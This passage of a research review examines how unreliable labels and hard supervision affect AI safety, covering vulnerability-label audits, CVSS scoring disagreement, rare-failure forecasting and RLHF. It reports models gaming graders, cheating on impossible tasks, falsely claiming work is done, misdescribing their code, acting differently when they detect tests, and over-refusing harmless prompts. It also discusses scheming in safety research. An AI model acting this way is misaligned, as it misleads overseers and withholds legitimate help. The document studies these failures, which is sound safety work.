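3. **Replay the input on the fixed version.** If the fault disappears, the patch probably addressed it.
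4. **Attribute the fault.** The agent checks whether the labelled function caused the fault or merely called the function that did.

One commit in the compression library Zstandard changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. The agent's first test was useless because the fault was in its own test code. It eventually built an input that made the old version write one byte past the end of a 192-byte space, while the fixed version returned an error. The agent traced the write to one function and confirmed that function's label. The developer had only added debugging messages to the other three, and their changed lines ran without causing a fault, so the agent relabeled them as not vulnerable.

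| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Tested but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully tested | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

If the agent's decisions are right, between 40.5% and 56.6% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul are correct, and between 55.7% and 89.4% of those in DiverseVul. The exact shares depend on the undecided and untested cases. The earlier hand audit found 39% and 65%, which roughly fits these ranges. The agent's whole audit cost about $60,000, or $1.67 per label.

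A confirmed label means only that the function has a real fault under the conditions of the test. The fault may not be the one in the CVE entry, and an attacker may not be able to reach it. In the Zstandard case, the entry described a conflict between operations running at the same time, but the agent found a missing size check.

### Do people agree with the agent?

Two reviewers, both study authors, checked 581 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 92.6% to 99% of the corrections. But they worked from the inputs, test code and logs that the agent had collected, so their review is good evidence that the verdicts follow from those materials and weaker evidence that the agent had not missed a better attack.

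Labels from the earlier audits provide a more independent test:

| Comparison | Dataset | Functions | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse's team | BigVul | 92 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Croft's team | BigVul | 63 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Risse's team and Croft's team | BigVul | 70 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Risse's team | DiverseVul | 87 | 78% | 0.50 |

On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse's team about as often as the two human teams agreed with each other. These figures leave out the functions the agent reached no decision on, which were probably harder than average.

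In 17 of the 21 BigVul disagreements with Risse's team, the agent confirmed a flaw in a function that the researchers considered secure. In seven of these cases, the researchers had attributed the flaw to another function, and in the other ten they thought the commit was not a security fix. The agent may have found real flaws unrelated to the patch. It may also have called some functions in ways that the real program never would. Zhang and Chen require test code to preserve the program's relevant safeguards, but the agent can confirm a flaw without proving that an attacker can reach it.

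### What wrong labels do to detector scores

Zhang and Chen then compared five AI detectors' F1 scores on the old and corrected labels. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags). Without retraining, all five detectors had lower F1 scores on the corrected test sets for both BigVul and DiverseVul. For CodeT5 on BigVul, recall stayed at 83%, but precision fell from 94% to 48% and F1 from 0.88 to 0.61. When the team excluded the functions whose labels had been corrected, precision was 80%, so most of the new false alarms were on functions that had been wrongly labeled vulnerable, and the detector had apparently learned to repeat the dataset's errors.

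Retraining CodeT5 on corrected labels raised its F1 to 0.70, and four of the five detectors improved on each dataset. But when the BigVul test left out the corrected labels, the original CodeT5 scored 0.82 and the retrained one 0.78. The benefit of retraining therefore depends on whether the corrections are right. The team also trained each version only once.

A detector can score well on the original labels without understanding code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple model only on how often each word appeared in a function, and it reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. Some newer tests pair each vulnerable function with its patched version, which makes such shortcuts harder to use. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites one such test on which every model scored between 49% and 54%. It also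 cites research attributing low scores to models giving both functions the same answer.

### Why a failed attack does not prove code safe

A tester can show that a function is vulnerable by finding one input that makes it fail, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out failure for every input and every way the program might call it. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years.

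Random testing can put an upper limit on how often a fault occurs. If n random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar inputs is below about 3/n, or three in a million after a million tests. That may be enough for accidental failures, but an attacker deliberately searches for rare inputs that trigger the fault and needs to find only one.

Zhang and Chen therefore do not let the agent reject a "vulnerable" label merely because its attack failed. To reject the label, the agent must keep complete logs, show that both the function and the disputed code ran, and save an input aimed at the suspected fault. It must use a tool that could have detected the fault, record how widely it searched, and check that it tested the whole function. It also needs a reason from the source code, such as a safeguard that handles the dangerous input. One BigVul entry, for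 example, contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the extract ran cleanly because the faulty code was in the missing part.

The agent had enough evidence to correct only 46% of the roughly 14,800 labels that it tested but could not confirm. Even a corrected label rules out only the suspected fault under the tested conditions. A machine-checked proof can establish more, but only for the properties someone has specified.

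Dataset builders usually give "safe" labels with far less evidence than "vulnerable" ones. BigVul's builders, for example, labeled every function in a patched file "safe" if the patch did not change it. Of the distinct functions labeled "vulnerable" in the three datasets, 10.5% are also labeled "safe" somewhere. VulValidate's corrected collection resolves those conflicts, but it still contains 521,701 "safe" labels, nearly all of them untested, alongside 15,890 confirmed vulnerable functions. If 1% of the "safe" functions had a flaw, that would add about 5,200 vulnerable functions.

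Sometimes neither label is right for a function on its own. One function in Google's TensorFlow Lite divides by a number it receives from elsewhere and crashes if that number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if the rest of the program lets a zero reach the function. All 151 real vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues identified depended on something outside the function. For 82 of 90 functions labeled "safe", the team could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. Better annotators cannot solve this problem, because the function alone doesn't contain the information they need, just as the health questions left out a patient's details.

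### How consistently do professionals rate severity?

Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide how urgently to fix a vulnerability. An evaluator answers eight questions, such as whether an attack works over a network, whether it requires the victim to do something, and how much confidential information the attacker could get. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. Evaluators judge each vulnerability individually, so labels taken from patches cannot explain their disagreements.

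In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four security problems each. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a malicious document, about 60% classed the attack as local and 40% as network-based. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on every vulnerability where the team examined whether an attack could affect other parts of the system.

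Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same problems again. They changed the severity category in 51 of 118 ratings (43%), and 68% of participants changed at least one. The team had chosen problems that experts found contentious, so everyday ratings may be more consistent.

Years of CVSS experience made no detectable difference to accuracy. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) similarly found little or no gap between security students and professionals who were all new to CVSS. Participants in the 2023 study who consulted the official guidance did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

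Organisations disagree too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with those from the companies and other bodies that register vulnerabilities. For 73% of these bodies, their scoring of a typical vulnerability differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight answers. Some of the differences are systematic, since the accuracy of a model trained on one organisation's ratings can fall by 40% when it is tested on another's.

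Some of the disagreement comes from missing information. Han, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, found that 59% of CVE descriptions did not give the root cause. Evaluators then need a rule for filling the gap. In one example from NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026), HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity as low. NVD rated both as high because the description listed nothing that would limit the damage. This difference is enough to raise the vulnerability from medium to high severity under the CVSS formula.

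### Does inconsistency grow with severity?

None of these studies directly tests whether people score dangerous vulnerabilities less consistently. The repeated ratings show no clear trend:

| Problem | Repeated ratings | Changed severity |
|---|---|---|
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 34% |
| Malicious script stored on a web page | 32 | 41% |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a document | 27 | 44% |
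| Missing safeguard against malicious scripts | 27 | 56% |

The version disclosure and the missing safeguard do no damage by themselves, yet they had the lowest and highest rates of change. The study covered only four problems, so it could easily have missed a real trend.

A larger study would also have to account for the unequal widths of the categories, since medium spans almost three points and critical only one. Lowering a score by half a point changes the category of a 9.2 but not of a 5.5, so ratings of severe vulnerabilities could seem less consistent even if the scoring errors were the same size. It would be better to compare answers to the eight questions.

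Inconsistent severity scores also make it harder to study whether the stakes affect supervision, because researchers need to sort cases by potential harm. CVSS would be an incomplete guide to that harm even if everyone used it the same way. Wunder and colleagues cite criticism that it ignores consequences for human life, such as when a flaw is in a medical device.

### Shortcut errors and expert errors

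A hand audit by Risse and colleagues found that the patch shortcut had given the wrong label to 146 of 300 functions, or 49%. Before discussing their answers, the two researchers who checked the labels disagreed on 18% of functions. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was wrong about 10% of the time, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. By this rough estimate, the shortcut was wrong about five times as often as one expert. The true gap could be smaller, because mistakes that both researchers made would not show up as disagreements.

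PrimeVul is further evidence that the shortcut causes most of the errors. The dataset also draws on security fixes but uses stricter labelling rules, and the agent confirmed 92% of its "vulnerable" labels. However, those rules may also have selected flaws that were easier to trace.

Careful labelling also does better than a simple rule at identifying the commit that first introduced a flaw. In *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026), an experienced programmer and an AI agent separately investigated 100 vulnerabilities and chose the same commit for 71. A second person settled the other 29. Kappa was also about 0.71, because the two would almost never match by chance. Two existing automatic methods reached an F1 of only 33% and 40%. In one case, both methods picked a 2018 commit in which a developer had moved faulty code to a new file, although the flaw dated from 2016.

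None of these audits sorted vulnerabilities by how hard they are for an expert to understand, so we don't know whether experts make more errors on harder ones. Stricter rules and test runs can remove many of the shortcut's errors, but a test run can't settle how severe a flaw is when evaluators interpret the scoring questions differently. Zhang and colleagues consider some of those differences legitimate. Others may shrink as the group that maintains CVSS expands its guidance, and Zhang's team found that scores have already become more consistent since 2025.

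## Does high consequence make supervision scarce even where the judgement is easy?

Evaluators disagree about how severe a software flaw is, but some dangerous outcomes are easy to recognise. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its patient records, nobody needs an expert to see that something went wrong. Supervision of such failures can still be scarce because developers seldom see them and can't safely produce them for study. Developers may also not be free to share the evidence, and some harm appears only years later.

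### How the stakes set the number of labels

Higher stakes increase the number of labels a developer needs, even if each label is just as easy to give. Suppose the developer will accept a fixed amount of expected harm, meaning the failure rate multiplied by the damage per failure. If each failure does ten times as much damage, the failure rate has to be ten times lower, and showing that it is takes ten times as many labelled tests.

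As with random tests of software, n tests without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. This limit is the failure rate p at which n independent outputs would have a 5% chance of all passing, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A developer therefore needs about three million labelled outputs with no failures to show that failures occur less than once in a million outputs. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Three million labels would cost $3 million at a dollar each, or about $48 million at the roughly $16 that each lawyer's judgement cost in JudgmentBench.

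Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At that failure rate, a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 daily failures.

### False alarms outnumber real ones

The calculation above assumes perfect labels. Suppose instead that one output in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer errs 1% of the time in each direction. This is far more accurate than most of the expert labels in medicine or law, but in a million outputs the false alarms still swamp the real ones:

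| | Dangerous outputs | Safe outputs | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One reviewer flags them | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| A second reviewer agrees | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| A third reviewer agrees | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Second and third reviews add little work here because the extra reviewers read only the outputs that the previous reviewer flagged, about 10,300 in total. But the calculation depends on reviewers making independent mistakes. If all three misjudge the same harmless outputs, those false alarms remain.

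Even with a million labels and exact knowledge of the reviewer's error rate, a developer using a single reviewer could hardly tell this system from a perfectly safe one. The reviewer would flag about 10,098 outputs from the dangerous system and 10,000 from the safe one, and such a count typically varies by about 100 by chance.

### When a developer can correct errors afterwards

Not every system needs such a low failure rate. In *Low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The system then only needs to behave well on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If a recipe chatbot starts to suggest dull dinners, its developer can label some of the bad suggestions and retrain it, and the delay does little harm. In a high-stakes setting, a single error can do damage that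 retraining can't undo.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the delay before the system can learn from a decision, and T the number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

With 100 times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times higher, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake and the limit guarantees nothing. The mathematics behind the limit covers models simpler than neural networks, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold for neural networks.

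When stakes are low, a developer needs labels only for a sample of recent outputs, because the system can learn from its mistakes as they appear, but when stakes are high, the developer needs labels for failures that haven't happened yet. Low-stakes settings still require good judgement. Christiano points out that things could go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

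### An easy judgement with a demanding target

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach very high reliability on a task that almost anyone could judge. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model read three sentences of a story and write the next one, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the filter, estimated the chance that each new sentence did so and blocked the sentence if that chance exceeded about 0.2%.

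The team first trained the filter on ordinary labelled stories. Contractors then looked for injuries it missed, at first unaided and later with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team added these missed examples to the training data, a technique called adversarial training.

To measure the result, two contractors labelled each of 100,033 new examples, and a third person settled disagreements. Injuries appeared in 2,447 of the examples. The original filter missed two of these, and the three adversarially trained versions each missed two or three. Two misses out of 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so more than 200,000 easy labels were too few to tell whether the extra training had helped. Detecting even a halving of the miss rate would have taken about a million examples.

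Searching for failures gave a clearer answer. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original filter and 26 minutes to fool the final one. This is evidence that the filter became harder to fool in the ways contractors tried, but the final filter still had some failures, and the result doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

The search also made the judgement harder. Contractors were supposed to submit a handwritten attack only if they believed it described an injury, but labellers called only 46% of the handwritten attacks in the training set injurious. Many were borderline. In one, a dead character sees her father smiling beside her in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. People looking for cases that fool a filter are likely to end up near the boundary of the definition, where other people disagree.

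### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers can also estimate how common a failure is before they observe it. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query that produces a safe answer today may have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one tomorrow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each test query and examined how the highest values grew as they tried more queries.

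In their method, the riskiest query among n has a probability Q of producing the bad behaviour, which follows roughly this rule:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

The constants c and b come from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.0045% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.67% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 10 and 5, so the value halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast value for the riskiest query in 10,000 is then 2.5, which is a probability of 8%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is 1.25, or 29%. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no dangerous answers.

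Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had evaluated. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker has good reason to send different ones.

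Several teams have since developed other approaches. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as only a thousandth of one. Their results matched those of brute-force testing but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million ordinary trials. It also finds that a model's errors on school maths problems cluster around a few inputs, such as one particular fraction. Concentrating on those inputs cut the number of trials by a factor of up to 156. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) steps through increasingly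 severe behaviour and multiplies the probabilities of each step. It tests this method on answers that run on far too long, which are costly but not catastrophic.

OpenAI has instead tried to make tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts of misbehaviour rates fell within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but one was 21 times too low. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were better for behaviours whose rates did change. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, because a simulation of a million conversations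 has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million.

These methods all need a cheap way to label large numbers of outputs:

| Study | Failure | What labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | dangerous instructions | mostly the probability of a set phrase or keyword |
| Williams and colleagues | misbehaviour in conversations | an AI grader |
| Angell and colleagues | harmful answers | an AI judge |
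| Kim and colleagues | wrong answers to maths problems | a known correct answer |
| Eshra and colleagues | overlong or repetitive answers | a count of the output |

These methods reduce the number of trials needed but cannot correct wrong labels. If an AI judge wrongly labels one in 1,000 safe answers as harmful, Angell and colleagues' method would put the rate of harm at about one in 1,000 or higher, however rare real harm is. Someone still has to check the judge, preferably on examples of the rare failure itself.

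### Failures that developers cannot stage

A developer who lacks examples might try to create some. Creating them is easy for injuries in fiction, but an agent that can send messages or change files might do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools by supplying the results a command or search would have produced. They gave it a copy of the relevant code and records of past tool use. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones then did no better than chance.

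Such realism matters because models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, supervisors could label its test behaviour accurately and still not learn how it behaves in real use. Simulated conversations came much closer to real ones, but even a perfect copy of past use would not include the situations that new abilities will create. Research on controlling future AI systems faces the same shortage of safe feedback.

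In biology, the most informative experiment would test whether AI helps people do something dangerous, but researchers use safer laboratory tasks instead. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from AI models of mid-2025. AI gave no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed one. Marshall and colleagues call such studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained.

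### Who can label hazardous material?

Testing what a model knows about dangerous biology is safer than testing what someone could do with that knowledge, but few people can write the questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that it took 57 expert virologists to produce the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory problems. The article notes that high barriers to working with dangerous pathogens have limited the number of people with the relevant skills. Those barriers help keep out potential attackers, but they also limit the supply of annotators.

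SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, required question-writers on one project to have done at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research, according to its guide for them. It offered $200 for each referred specialist who contributed five or more questions good enough to keep.

Even qualified experts cannot ask everything they might want to. The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the main tests of dangerous knowledge, but it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. It therefore measures knowledge related to the risk but does not show whether someone could carry out an attack.

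Other tests include more sensitive questions and restrict who can see them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two examples and restricts access to the full set of 107. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had to agree not to share the questions they saw. Marshall and colleagues report that most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt on one of the most dangerous themes, but identify the theme only by a code.

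This secrecy is reasonable, but it makes errors harder to find. Outsiders discovered many of the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, and few people can read the questions in a restricted biology test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the only biological risk tests in use whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, usually because some example questions were public.

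Privacy restricts other data. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed it, and excluded business customers. The best evidence came from private conversations that only AI developers hold. With WildChat, a public collection of older chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outside auditors can still do useful work with public data, at least on common problems in ordinary chat.

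### Outcomes that arrive years later

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts soon after release because the misbehaviour was visible in the conversation. Other outcomes take much longer to appear. If a model recommends a building material that starts to fail after ten years, an engineer who approves it today is predicting that it will last. By the time anyone can check that prediction, the developer will have replaced the model many times.

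Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that stay unknown for years. Developers then have to train on someone's current estimate of the outcome. In Christiano's formula, the upper limit on total loss grows in proportion to the feedback delay k, so modest errors can add up to a large loss if the system repeats them before feedback arrives. This can happen even when the eventual outcome, such as a cracked wall, is easy to judge.

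### Do high stakes also improve supervision?

High stakes can attract more money and care. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check long solutions in full, whereas each of BioTIER's 542 prompts had to pass three rounds of review and win consensus approval. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote those prompts, which test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. Redwood paid for at least two labels on every test example. Clearer rules can also help, as they probably did when clinicians rated chatbots' responses to suicide risk.

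Nobody gave the same task to reviewers at different stakes, so this evidence doesn't show that labels become more accurate as the stakes rise. Requiring consensus may remove the prompts experts disagree on, leaving a set that is easier to judge than real requests. Extra reviewers help most with cases that developers already have.

BioTIER's labels are also reliable partly because its graders answered an easier question. Three AI graders decided whether each answer contained the requested information, and they agreed about 96% of the time. They did not judge whether the information was correct or would help an attacker, which matters more for the risk but takes far more expertise to assess.

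Where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, developers can also use less certain labels by treating doubtful cases as dangerous. Redwood did this in training, and its filters blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did almost no harm, because the story model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. False alarms do more harm when people need a particular answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of BioTIER's risky prompts, more than any other model tested, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones, mostly on topics close to the boundary. To reduce those refusals without letting dangerous answers through, developers need accurate labels for the cases that are hardest to classify.

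## What do flawed judgements of hard tasks do to safety-critical behaviour?

When developers train a model on wrong labels for hard cases, the model can learn which mistakes reviewers fail to notice. Missing a misread story has small consequences, but missing a false claim that a job is finished, or flawed research on whether a new AI system is safe to release, is more serious.

### Training removes the errors reviewers can see

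When a model is trained on human approval, a correct answer earns the same reward as one with a mistake too subtle for the reviewer to notice.

Suppose a reviewer approves every correct answer and every subtly wrong one, and rejects only the plainly wrong ones. Training then eliminates the rejected kind and leaves the other two in the same proportion. Out of every 100 answers, this gives:

| | Easier task, before | Easier task, after | Harder task, before | Harder task, after |
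|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 86 | 10 | 25 |
| Subtly wrong | 10 | 14 | 30 | 75 |
| Plainly wrong | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Training makes the model more accurate on both tasks, but the reviewer goes from catching 75% of the errors on the easier task and 67% on the harder one to catching none on either. On the harder task, the reviewer's approval rate rises from 40% to 100%, although three-quarters of the answers are still wrong.

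The example may be too optimistic about training, because it keeps the ratio of correct to subtly wrong answers fixed. Reinforcement learning favours whichever approved answer the model can produce most reliably, and on a hard problem that may be a convincing wrong one. Accuracy could then stay flat or fall. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

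### Reviewers who tried harder and did worse

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this with human reviewers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The study used two tasks with reliable answer keys. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

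The team trained small models with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, it tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so it simulated a reviewer. Students in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the simulated reviewer rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

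Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 reviewers of the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The ten reviewers of the programs were engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

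| Task and reward | Reviewers' error rate, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points. Reviewers with an error rate of 58.5% do worse than a coin toss, so a majority vote of several such reviewers would probably be even less accurate than one reviewer alone.

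Most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Accepting more wrong programs raises both reviewers' approval rate and their error rate, while accepting more right ones raises approval but lowers error. If correctness stayed the same, the increase in accepted wrong programs is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and error, or (14.3 + 14.4)/2 = 14.35 points, which is practically the whole rise in approval for programming. The same calculation for the first reading reward gives about 11 points more wrong answers accepted and 5 points fewer right ones.

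Reviewers of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious slips that students looked for first. One of them passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its errors were easier to catch. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often.

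Wen and colleagues also trained models with a correct reward, which they gave only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong outputs fooled reviewers much less than they did after training on the flawed rewards. So the models were able to improve, and the errors in the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made models misleading.

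It is less clear how much worse reviewers get in practice. Three minutes is not enough to read a passage that would take most people about a quarter of an hour, and the gap between two easy tests and 34 encourages programs that pass only the easy ones. Reviewers with more time would presumably have caught more. But the people whose judgements trained the first reading reward had no time limit, and training on their judgements still produced arguments that misled the later reviewers.

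The team also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on failures developers create on purpose may therefore miss those that ordinary training produces by accident.

### Later evidence of models playing to the grader

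Experiments from 2026 found related behaviour, though with automatic rewards instead of human reviewers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose score on a proxy for quality stopped reflecting its correctness during training. Its answers became longer and persistently non-committal, with more citations and jargon. The measured drop in accuracy on the 84 test questions came entirely from answers that no longer followed the required format, so the model may have kept its legal knowledge but stopped giving usable answers.

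A larger worry is that a model that learns to exploit flawed tasks could also misbehave elsewhere. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 tasks they knew to be exploitable. The model then misbehaved in settings very different from those tasks. The researchers flagged "grader sycophancy", one of several patterns of reasoning aimed at the score instead of the task, in 27% of episodes. Because they had chosen the tasks for their flaws, the experiment doesn't show how much misbehaviour a more typical mixture of tasks would cause.

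Neither experiment measured whether people became worse at judging the output. Wen and colleagues' result remains the more direct evidence on that question, although their study used small models and short time limits.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

Developers can make one kind of dishonesty easy to label by setting an impossible task. If the tests for a coding problem require contradictory results, an honest model has to report that it failed. Any apparent success must be cheating, which a reviewer can recognise without understanding the code.

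Models have often failed such tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task. The two rates measure different behaviour, so they can't be used to rank the models.

The effect of an explicit instruction is more revealing. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these cheating rates:

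| | Coding, no instruction | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use, neutral prompt | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in every column, but it still cheated on one in five coding problems when told not to. Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it on computer tasks.

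Newer models seem more honest about unfinished work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have finished a task. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which summarises an earlier card, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure" than recent models, in that it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when the harm seemed low.

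The most recent results are harder to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models tasks with tempting shortcuts rather than impossible tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. This rate was so low, and Fable's account of its own work so plausible, that the graders reporting the remaining cheating at first seemed faulty. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in Fable's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code, and that the differences changed what the code did.

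This is one tentative investigation over a couple of days, and it doesn't establish that training taught the model to misdescribe its work. But it fits the pattern we would expect from the mechanism, because the visible cheating mostly disappeared and an attentive reviewer almost missed what was left.

### How a safety assessment can be wrong without any cheating

In all these cases someone could in the end compare the output with the truth. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research where nobody can, because its purpose is to predict how a more powerful system will behave. Developers hope to hand more of this research to AI agents, with each generation of agents helping to assess the next. The argument supposes that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. It runs as follows:

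1. Before developers deploy a new model, they need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing that estimate involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers must decide what indirect tests imply about real behaviour, and combine many uncertain results into one conclusion.
3. People make systematic mistakes on such tasks. Research by people will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, and so will research by agents trained on human approval.
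4. Errors in the agents' research are likely to be harder to find than errors in human research.
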